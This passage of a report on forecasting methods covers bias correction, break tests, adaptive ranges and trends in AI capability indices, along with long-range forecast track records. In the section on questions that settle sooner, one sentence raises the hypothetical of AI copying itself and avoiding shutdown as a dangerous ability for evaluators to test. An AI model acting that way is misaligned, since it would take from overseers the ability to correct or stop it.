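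ECMWF splits the mean squared error into three parts, which shows how much these corrections can achieve. The first comes from bias and the second from forecasts that vary too much or too little, and a correction can reduce both to zero. The third comes from the lack of correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Shifting or scaling the forecasts can't remove it, because that would take better information about each case.

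Probabilities need a different formula, since adding or multiplying can push them below 0% or above 100%. Logistic adjustment works on the odds:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the stated probability and p′ is the adjusted one. Changing a moves all the probabilities up or down, and a value of b below 1 pulls them towards 50%. For Mason's overconfident forecaster, whose forecasts of 80% and 20% should have been 60% and 40%, a = 0 and b = 0.29 correct both. These values also turn a forecast of 95% into about 70%, but this forecaster has never said 95% before, so that adjustment depends entirely on the assumed formula.

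### When correction does harm

Rescaling made System 3's forecasts worse in most cases, even though they varied too little, because stretching them to the observed variance also enlarged the part that was wrong. If forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes and 0.7 times the right amplitude, their mean squared error is 0.65 of the observed variance. Scaling them up to the full amplitude raises it to 0.80. System 4 gained from rescaling because its correlation was very high (0.88 for those summer temperatures).

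Choosing the amplitude that gives the smallest squared error avoids this, but Ferranti warns that it risks damping forecasts unrealistically towards zero when they perform poorly. The hindcast scores may then be as good as possible, but users rarely get a warning of an unusual season. The damage is worse if the correlation was low only by chance in a short record.

Some corrections fail because records of AI forecasts are so short. In the AI Digest survey, all three yes-or-no questions that have been resolved came out "yes". Fitting a logistic adjustment to those outcomes pushes the intercept a up without limit, which turns every future forecast into 100%. A forecaster can prevent this by starting with no adjustment (a = 0 and slope b = 1) and moving away from it only as far as the evidence justifies, which is very little with three outcomes.

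A correction based on one group of questions may make forecasts for another group worse. In the same survey, the median forecast rise was 74% of the actual rise on OSWorld and 57% on Cybench. Scaling up the SWE-bench Verified forecast to correct for those misses would have raised it from 88% to about 97%. The actual score was 80.9%, so the miss would have more than doubled. A similar correction would also have worsened the forecast of public concern, which was already too high.

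Forecasters may also have already corrected for past errors. Many people who follow AI know that forecasts of benchmark scores since 2022 were often too low, and some have raised their own forecasts as a result. Adjusting their 2026 forecasts for the 2022 error would correct for it twice. The error may also change direction, as it did for the wind forecasts at Schwerin, and the old correction would then add to the new error.

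A correction needs the same rolling test as the method it corrects. At each past date, the forecaster estimates the correction only from errors known by then, applies it to the next forecast and compares the result with the uncorrected one. The error of a two-year forecast made in January 2024 isn't known until January 2026, so at long lead times the correction is always based on old forecasts. If the corrected forecasts aren't clearly more accurate, it is better to leave the central forecast uncorrected and widen the range. Either way, the archive should keep both versions so that people can later check whether the correction helped.

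## How forecasts fail when the process changes

Correcting a forecast using its past errors works only while new errors resemble old ones, which they often don't when the process changes. The right response depends on the kind of change, which may not be clear from the first few errors.

### Four changes and the errors they leave

Take an invented index that has risen by 8 points a year, and a method that forecasts it one and two years ahead, usually to within about 2 points. One of these changes happens just after the forecaster has issued new forecasts:

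| Change | Forecast for one year ahead | Forecast for two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The level jumps by 6 points, then growth continues at 8 a year | 6 points too low | 6 points too low |
| Growth rises to 15 points a year | 7 points too low | 14 points too low |
| The random shocks become twice as large | Right on average, but typical misses double | The same |
| A predictor loses half its effect. The method assumed 4 points per doubling of training compute, which doubles twice a year, and each doubling now adds 2 | 4 points too high | 8 points too high |

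After one year, the jump and the faster growth have produced almost the same error, but they call for different responses. Restarting the forecast from the latest value corrects it from then on if the cause was a jump. If growth has changed, restarting removes the accumulated error, but a new one builds up at 7 points a year.

Larger shocks push more outcomes outside the forecast ranges, but the high and low misses cancel out in the average error. These shocks are also hard to detect with forecasts that use only three categories. For example, if the spread of winter temperatures grows by 30% around the same average, the chance of a winter in the old warmest third rises only from 33% to 37%, but the chance of one in the old warmest 5% doubles to about 10%.

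While compute keeps doubling at a steady rate, a weaker predictor looks the same as slower growth. To tell them apart, the forecaster can compare models of the same age that used different amounts of compute, or wait until compute growth speeds up or slows down.

The diagnosis also depends on the scale used for the scores. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU with their scores on a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, MMLU-Pro scores rose almost one for one with MMLU scores (a slope of 0.98), so the change of test looked like a shift in level. In percentage points the slope was 1.31, which someone tracking progress across the two tests could mistake for faster growth. Six models are too few to show which description is right.

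### What changes in seasonal forecasting

Warming raises the average winter temperature, so the chance that a winter falls in the warmest third of past decades' winters is no longer 33%. If the average rises by only half a standard deviation of the year-to-year variation, that chance increases to 53%.

A shared trend can make forecasts look considerably more skilful than they are. Suppose a region warms by 0.9 °C over 30 winters, and single winters vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. Forecasts with the same trend and spread, but otherwise random, will have a correlation of about 0.43 with the observed temperatures. Removing the trend from both eliminates the correlation.

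The real skill of seasonal forecasts varies too, because much of it comes from El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and affects weather far away. Calmanti and Dell'Aquila (2024), in *Evaluation of the hit-rate of seasonal forecasts for tercile categories*, used hindcasts for 1993–2016 from eight centres to count how often the category forecast as most likely occurred. Guessing would give a rate of 33%, and the hindcasts exceeded 70% only for temperature in regions around the Pacific that El Niño directly affects. In South-East Asia, a strong El Niño kept temperatures above normal from December 1997 to October 1998, and most forecasts issued in 1998 predicted this at every lead time.

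Hit rates depended little on which centre made the forecast. This suggests that a record with several strong El Niños will look better than one without them, whichever model a centre uses. Calmanti and Dell'Aquila didn't remove the warming trend, so the trend may account for some of the 70%.

A few unusual years can account for nearly all of a method's apparent skill. In an example from Mason, one model's forecasts of January–March rainfall at Kalbarri in Western Australia had a correlation of 0.39 with the outcomes for 1971–2000. Without the three wettest years, the correlation falls to 0.08. Over a later period with no very wet years, the same model might appear to have lost its skill.

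In the longest test of this kind, Weisheimer, Schaller and colleagues (2017, *Atmospheric seasonal forecasts of the twentieth century*) ran one version of ECMWF's atmospheric model for all 110 winters from 1900 to 2009. They looked at the North Atlantic Oscillation, the varying pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland, which strongly influences whether northern Europe gets a mild, wet winter or a cold, dry one. The model predicted it less well from the 1950s to the 1970s than before or after. Poorer observations can't easily explain this, because observations were even sparser in the early decades.

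Weisheimer and colleagues describe the differences in skill between decades as only marginally significant, so even 110 winters are too few to establish that the model's skill changed. They also gave the model the observed sea temperatures, which a live forecast wouldn't have. They still take the differences seriously because skill rose and fell with features of the atmospheric circulation. A centre that tests its model only on recent decades can't be sure the model's skill will last if the circulation changes again.

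### Shifts in level and how to limit the damage

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that one kind of change causes most serious forecast failures. In *Forecasting Economic Time Series* (1998) and later books and papers, they identify it as a shift in the level to which a quantity tends to return, or in its average rate of growth. Suppose a quantity y tends to return to a level μ:

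y(next) = μ + ρ(y − μ) + shock

If ρ is 0.8 and μ rises by 10, forecasts made with the old μ will be too low on average by (1 − 0.8) × 10 = 2 points one period ahead and by (1 − 0.8⁵) × 10 = 6.7 points five periods ahead. The errors keep the same sign because every forecast returns towards the old μ.

Now suppose μ stays the same and ρ falls to 0.5. The one-period error is −0.3(y − μ), which is negative when y is above its usual level and positive when it is below. These errors average to zero. A large error in μ therefore produces a run of misses in one direction, but a large error in ρ may not.

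Clements and Hendry offer remedies that shorten the period of forecast failure after such a shift, but they don't claim that anyone can predict the shift itself. One remedy, intercept correction, adds the latest error to the next forecast. Another, differencing, drops the old level from the model and predicts the next change from recent changes. In the most extreme form of differencing, the forecaster assumes that the next change will equal the last one.

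Forecasting methods that rely on the most recent data adapt quickly but also react to noise. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a forecast three periods ahead has an error variance of 4.5K² if it uses the average of the last six changes and 12K² if it uses only the latest one, where K is the standard deviation of one period's shock. If the growth rate has not changed, using only the latest change makes the typical error about 1.6 times as large. If the growth rate has shifted and only the latest change reflects the new rate, using that change alone gives a smaller typical error once the shift exceeds about 1.1K.

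Measures of AI progress don't return to a fixed level, so the shift that damages forecasts is usually a change in their growth rate. It is therefore important to detect such a change early.

### Testing for a break

The basic break test compares two fits to the same data. The forecaster fits one trend to the whole record, then a trend that can change at a given date, and calculates

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / q] / [RSS₂ / (n − k)]

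RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums of squared errors for the single trend and the broken trend, q is the number of extra coefficients in the broken trend, k is its total number of coefficients, and n is the number of observations. A large F means the break improves the fit by more than chance would explain.

The usual threshold for F applies only if the forecaster chose the break date in advance. Most people try every date and keep the one with the largest F, which is fairly often large even when nothing has changed. Donald Andrews worked out the correct thresholds in 1993. For a single changing coefficient and a large sample, the 5% threshold rises from 3.8 to about 8.7 if the search covers the middle 70% of the record.

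Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies the same idea to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch took the 17 that set a new record and fitted two straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines join. The lines fit best when joined at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it, an acceleration of 85%, which Epoch rounds to 90% in its headline.

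To measure the uncertainty, Epoch repeated the analysis on resampled data:

| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| New rate divided by old rate | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The evidence that growth sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for when it did or by how much. AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise extra coefficients, both favoured the broken trend. AIC also favoured it in about 90% of the resampled data sets, and BIC in about 80%. Epoch's AIC values imply that the break reduced the squared error by about 42%, which gives an F statistic of about 10. That is above both thresholds, but neither threshold is exact for 17 records that can only rise and come from overlapping sets of benchmarks.

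The estimate of the old rate is the weakest part of the analysis because only six of the 17 records precede the break, and four of those date from December 2021 to March 2022. The data have also been revised. Epoch's analysis dated Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 132 to May 2024, but its later data list the May version at 127 and a September version at 133. A revision like that could move the estimated break by months.

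### A break, a curve or a different scale

A model with one break will give a date for the break even if progress sped up gradually. Epoch didn't compare its two-line fit with smooth exponential growth. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, says that real accelerations may be more continuous. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, compared several curves, including one that keeps steepening, by how well each predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed acceleration, and a pair of separate straight lines predicted those three best.

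In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the record-setting reasoning models, starting with o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024. Their scores rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models up to February 2025. This suggests that the change came from a new kind of model, not from faster progress with the old kind. But Epoch counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so nobody can check how the trend for other models would have continued.

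A more basic objection is that the index has no natural unit. *General capability*, a forum post, compares it to IQ, where nobody can say that going from 85 to 100 is the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its statistical model determines the other distances. If that model stretched the upper part of the scale, steady progress would look like acceleration. But Epoch found a similar break in METR's time horizon, which is measured in hours and accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The scale is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change, though it could affect its size.

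### How much of the past to use

Once the growth rate may have changed, the forecaster has to decide whether to use the old data. Suppose the rate changed by d, k periods ago, and there are m periods of data. The last k periods give an unbiased but noisy estimate of the new rate. The full record gives a steadier estimate, which is wrong by d × (m − k)/m on average. The full record has the smaller expected squared error when

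d² < K² × m / [k(m − k)]

The lead time cancels out, so it doesn't affect how much data to keep. With ten half-years of data, a change four half-years ago and shocks of 0.4 doublings, the forecaster should keep all the data unless the rate changed by more than about 0.26 doublings per half-year. *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2007) shows more generally that keeping some data from before a break often makes forecasts more accurate.

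In practice the forecaster doesn't know d or k. Averaging the forecasts from several windows is a reasonable solution, because the result doesn't depend entirely on one estimate of the date.

### A forecast from December 2024

On 17 December 2024, OpenAI released o1, which scores 142.7 on the ECI. Suppose a forecaster had to predict the record on 3 September 2026, 1.7 years later. Growth of about 8 points a year gives a forecast of 156, and growth of 15 points a year gives 168. A forecast that gives the two rates equal weight averages 162. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on the target date, scored 167.

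Those two rates come from data up to December 2025, so nobody had them at the time. With only the records set by December 2024, the result would have depended heavily on the window:

| Data used | Points a year | Forecast for September 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 26 | 187 | 20 too high |
| The last 12 months | 16 | 171 | 4 too high |
| Since GPT-4, March 2023 | 9 | 159 | 8 too low |

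The 12-month window did best, but a forecaster in December 2024 had no reason to prefer it. Even this table contains leakage, because Epoch didn't publish the method until 2025 and the scores come from its September 2026 data. A forecaster in 2024 would have had to work from separate benchmarks.

People could have known that reasoning models had raised scores very quickly, but not whether this was a jump in level or a new growth rate. The forecast is 156 if o1 was a one-off gain and progress then returned to its old pace, and 168 if the pace itself had changed. The even mixture of the two therefore fairly describes what the evidence supported.

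It took a long time for new data to distinguish the two paths. GPT-5 set a record of 150 in August 2025, halfway between the slow path (147.8) and the fast one (152.3). In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1, closer to the fast path (157.4) than the slow one (150.5). A forecaster who had initially considered the paths equally likely, and expected models to scatter around them by about 2 points, should then have given the fast path a probability of about 87%. By then, less than nine months of the original lead time remained.

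Todd, whose early forecasts often lay halfway between the two trends, adds that he also gave too little weight to a further acceleration. But a single number halfway between the trends isn't the best way to express that kind of doubt. Suppose each path has a standard deviation of 3 points. The logarithmic scores for an outcome of 167 are as follows (lower is better):

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
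| Fast path only, centred on 168 | 2.1 |
| Half fast path, half slow path | 2.8 |
| A single range centred on 162, also with a standard deviation of 3 | 3.4 |
| Slow path only, centred on 156 | 8.7 |

The even mixture never scores more than ln 2, or about 0.69, worse than the better of its two parts. Choosing the wrong path alone would have worsened the score by nearly ten times that much. The range centred on 162 does worse than the mixture because it gives most of its probability to values that neither path predicts.

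### Checking whether the better method has changed

A forecaster who runs a short-window and a long-window method side by side can check which currently scores better. An average over the whole record may hide a reversal, since one method may score better before a change and the other after it. Giacomini and Rossi (2010) propose a test for this in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*. At each date, the forecaster sums the differences between the two methods' scores in a window around that date and divides the sum by √w × s, where w is the number of comparisons in the window and s is the standard deviation of the differences over the whole record (adjusted if neighbouring differences are correlated). The test statistic is the largest absolute value across all dates.

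Because the forecaster looks at many windows, the 5% threshold rises from the usual 1.96 to about 3.0 when each window covers 30% of the record. Suppose one method is better by 2 points on average in the first half of the record and worse by 2 in the second, so the average difference over the whole record is zero. Individual differences have a standard deviation of 2 around each half's average. With 100 comparisons, a window of 30 within one half gives a test statistic of about 3.9, which is enough to detect the reversal. With 40 comparisons, a window of 12 gives about 2.4, which isn't enough.

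No series of long-range AI forecasts has even 40 independent comparisons. The test is more useful for short-range forecasts, where a reversal might be an early sign of problems at longer lead times.

### Ranges that adapt, and why they adapt late

Another approach leaves the central forecast alone and adjusts the width of its range. A conformal interval takes its width directly from past errors. For an 80% range, the forecaster uses a width that would have covered 80% of them. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update that percentage after every outcome:

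a(next) = a(now) + γ × (target − miss)

Here "target" is the intended share of misses, and "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The next range is wide enough to have covered a share 1 − a of past errors. With a target of 20% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers a from 20% to 16%, which widens the next range. A hit instead raises a to 21%. Four hits cancel one miss, so over time about a fifth of outcomes fall outside.

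This works however the process changes, but only in the long run. After T outcomes, the actual share of misses can differ from the target by at most (0.8 + γ)/(γT) in this example. That limit is 17 percentage points after 100 outcomes, but 85 points after 20, which is too loose to guarantee anything. A larger γ speeds up the adjustment but makes the width fluctuate more, and after a run of misses the rule can produce an infinitely wide range.

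A long lead time adds a delay that no choice of γ removes. Suppose that every month a forecaster predicts the ECI two years ahead by assuming growth of 8 points a year, with a range of 6 points either way, and that growth rises to 15 points a year in April 2024. The gap between outcomes and the old path then grows by 7 points a year. Ignoring random scatter, outcomes first fall outside the range in March 2025, when the forecast from March 2023 comes due. The forecaster can respond to that miss only by widening new ranges, which apply to March 2027 onward, because the ranges for the two years in between have already been issued. By April 2026, the forecasts coming due are 14 points too low, reflecting two full years of the faster growth.

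Forecasters can look for an earlier warning in the same method's short-range errors. At one quarter ahead, the faster growth produces an average error of only 1.75 points, so the expected total over four quarters is 7 points. Chance alone would typically produce a total of about 4 points, if ordinary scatter is 2 points per quarter and the errors are independent. A year of short-range errors would therefore suggest a change without establishing it. Checking them is still better than waiting for the two-year forecasts to fail, and forecasters can use judgement to widen the ranges on their long-range forecasts in the meantime.

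### AI-assisted research

By November 2026, forecasters had reason to suspect another change. Epoch's trend, fitted to records up to June, predicted a score of 168 for early November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. The website Globaia reports a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 that month, at the top of the range. This alone is weak evidence, partly because Epoch refits the index as it adds results. GPT-4 scores 126 in the data behind the trend but 122 on Globaia's chart, so the two editions of the index aren't quite comparable.

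The stronger evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, published on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that 80% of the speed-up comes from using AI in the research itself.

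If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the growth rate could keep rising, and any forecast based on a fixed trend would eventually be too low. That would be a more serious failure than the one in 2024. But the data also fit less dramatic explanations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

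The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. Globaia notes that adding other companies' models lowers it from 1.9 to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic may have been behind its competitors in 2025 and then caught up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or the competitors' earlier models may have been tuned to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look fast by comparison.

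Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says that publishing it could show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

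A forecaster for 2027 should therefore consider at least three paths. If the level jumped and growth has returned to its old rate, 2027 will bring roughly one year of progress at the earlier pace. If the new rate holds, 2027 will bring roughly two years of such progress. If progress speeds up further progress, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years, according to Globaia. In August, even the project's most bullish forecaster gave less than a 4% chance to a pace as fast as METR's estimate, so the forecasters' ranges were probably too narrow.

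### Compute limits, saturation and pauses

Compute could limit progress even if AI keeps improving the research. Matheus Popst, commenting on a forum, suggests that the recent acceleration may be temporary, because companies are scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point. For example, if a new training method uses 1% of a company's compute and its share grows tenfold each year, it will use all the compute after two years. Its use can then grow only as fast as the company's total compute. Popst also points out that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools, in his view, gave researchers much help. If so, AI-assisted research can't explain the 2024 acceleration, though it could still explain a later one.

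METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion and changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Money for more compute is also growing faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and 8 in 2026 so far, on an annualised basis.

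The combined growth rate in that series can also rise without either company speeding up. OpenAI's revenue has been growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and Anthropic's by about 10, so the combined rate moves towards 10 as Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total. A forecaster should therefore extend the two companies' trends separately and ask how long Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year.

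Saturation is another possibility, but it can mean either that AI progress slows or that the tests become too easy to measure it. The ECI is less affected by the second problem than any single benchmark, but it has become less precise for the most capable models. Epoch's 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5, though this is partly because o1 lies between the index's two fixed points. A real slowdown would therefore take longer to detect than it would have in 2024. There was little sign of one by September 2026, when Astra scored 167, slightly above Epoch's trend value of 165.

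Companies could also slow progress deliberately. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea. But Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. At the time of Amodei's call, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before.

A short pause in training would mainly lower the level of the index. At 14 points a year, a three-month pause would leave the index 3.5 points below its old trend, and it would stay there if growth resumed at the same rate. The gap could be smaller if research continued during the pause and companies then caught up. If companies paused only releases, public results would level off while internal models continued to improve, and the first release afterwards would look like a jump. Forecasters should state whether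 their forecasts allow for a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts do not, so they could not be judged right or wrong if a pause happened.

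## Checking forecasts whose outcomes are years away

Nobody can score a forecast about 2045 until 2045. Before then, readers can check how forecasts with similar lead times turned out in other fields, whether a forecaster's statements are consistent with each other, and whether the forecaster's revisions make sense. These checks can expose a bad forecast, but a forecast can pass all of them and still be wrong.

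### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The best long-range record with stated probabilities comes from world politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers after the last deadline had passed. The table gives average Brier scores:

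| Subject and lead time | How often it happened | Experts on the subject | Other forecasters | Base-rate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
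| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The base-rate forecast gives every case the frequency in the second column. Nobody knew those frequencies in advance, so this reference is harder to beat than a base-rate forecast made at the time would have been. On nuclear weapons, the experts still had a skill of about 0.5 at 25 years. On borders, expertise made no difference, and skill fell from about 0.36 at ten years to 0.12 at 25. The average of everyone's forecasts beat most individual forecasts, and averaging helped most at the longest lead time.

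This is evidence that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it rests on few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. They account for all five "yes" outcomes at 25 years, with Pakistan and North Korea counted twice because both rounds asked about them. The significance tests treat 126 combinations of country, round and lead time as separate cases, which makes the experts' advantage look more certain than it is. Tetlock and his co-authors also concede that they chose slow-changing subjects in a calm period to give forecasters a fair chance, whereas AI capability has changed quickly.

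The same experts gave nuclear war an 11% chance within 25 years, while the others gave it 18%. The experts scored better because no war happened. If a war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73). For the century to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same probability, 40% and 42%, so the experts' better record doesn't help anyone choose between the two forecasts.

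### What old technology forecasts show

Retrospective studies of long-range technology forecasts report success rates from 14% to 76%, partly because they measure different things. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 statements from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. Ten scientists working for the US Army judged whether each technology would exist by then, giving partial credit for partly correct statements. The average score was 0.76. A technology that had arrived by 1999 counted as a success, since the question was only whether it existed by 2020.

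Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a stricter test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They graded forecasts that named a year, and counted one as successful if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of that year. A forecast made in 1980 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1994 and 2006. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, as did 14% of longer ones. The dates were too early about as often as too late. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would.

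The figure of 0.76 is hard to interpret for several reasons:

- Kott and Perconti left out publications and statements that were too vague to grade, and removed the caveats from the rest. A forecaster who had written "possible, if research succeeds" got the same grade as one who was certain.
- They had no reference forecast, so nobody can tell how many of the 81 were easy.
- They didn't count technologies that appeared without anyone having predicted them. They call this perhaps the study's most serious limitation. A cautious forecaster who named only three safe technologies could have scored a perfect 1.
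- They published in 2018, two years before the deadline.
- Some statements contradict each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns on any air or ground platform.

Statements about information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar gap in 100 forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct. Albright suggests that steady trends in computing cost and capability were already visible in 1967. This is mildly encouraging for AI forecasts, but only while AI's own trends continue.

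Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a large, varied set of forecasts made at least ten years ahead that avoided such problems and found none. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Another was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so their calibration couldn't be checked even if every forecast were graded perfectly. Muehlhauser isn't convinced by the random-guess comparison that Fye and colleagues used.

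### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

The best-known study of AI predictions is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

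The collection drew on public statements rather than a random sample of opinion, and people who expect AI soon are probably more likely to make such statements. Armstrong also had to reduce each statement to a single date, although some gave a range or only a vague phrase. Most importantly, human-level AI had not arrived, so the study couldn't measure how accurate the open predictions were.

Its results give little reason to trust a date just because an expert chose it, but they don't show that predictions whose dates haven't yet passed are wrong. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, the record will contain decades of failed predictions followed by some good ones, and the two groups could still have looked alike before the outcome was known.

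### Questions that settle sooner

Forecasters often propose checking a long-range forecast with a question that resolves in a few years. This works only if the answer would change the long-range forecast, and forecasters can estimate the size of that change before they choose the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* gives an example. A person thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. They give some intermediate event a 20% chance. If it happens, they will lower their forecast to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7%. These numbers fit together, because the average of the two later forecasts, weighted by their chances, has to equal today's:

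0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

By this person's own probabilities, the expected logarithmic score of a 25% forecast is 0.562. After the intermediate question is resolved, the score will be 0.533 on average, about 5% better. Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would bring the score to 0, so the intermediate answer is about 5% as informative as the final one. A question has almost no value by this measure if its answer is nearly certain or if either answer would leave the forecast at 25%, even if the question is interesting for other reasons.

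The institute used this approach in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their views on catastrophe by 2100.

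One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants whose forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart, the institute estimated that the answer would narrow the gap to about 21.5 points on average, a reduction of about 5%. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability would narrow it even less. People can therefore check benchmark forecasts for years and learn little about this disagreement.

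The discussion also did little to change either group's forecasts. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because of the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4. In the much larger 2022 tournament, four months of discussion similarly left both sides' views largely unchanged (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

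The collaboration had 22 participants and recruited its concerned group through the funder's staff and the effective altruism community, so it can't represent specialists in general. It may also have missed better questions. But the two groups mostly agreed that powerful AI would arrive by 2100 (medians of 90% and 88%) and disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045, so few events before 2030 could show which group is closer to being right.

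Writing down the conditional forecasts also lets anyone check in 2030 whether participants changed their forecasts as they said they would. Someone who said they would move from 25% to 6% but moved only to 22% may have learned something else in the meantime, or may hold the view more firmly than they admitted.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately on the same question, and each person is scored on how close they come to the other group's median. If the other group is trying to find the truth, an honest estimate is usually a good guess at its median, so forecasters have a reason to work carefully even on a question that won't be resolved for 75 years. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposed the method and tested it on questions whose answers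 could also be checked. Forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for being right.

The weakness of scoring forecasts against another group's median is that the whole group can be wrong. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for Olympiad gold by 2025 was 2.3%. If rewards had depended on the squared distance from that median, a participant who said 60% would have had a penalty of 0.33, while one who said 2% would have had almost none. Because the event did happen, the 60% forecast has a Brier score of 0.16 and the 2% forecast 0.96. Forecasters who know something the other group doesn't have to leave it out of their forecasts to score well.

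The choice of group can also matter more than the forecaster's judgement. To score well on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, a forecaster should answer about 0.1% if the other group is the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration and about 20% if it is the concerned specialists. A good reciprocal score therefore shows that a forecaster understands how a particular group thinks, which is useful but does not show that the forecast is accurate.

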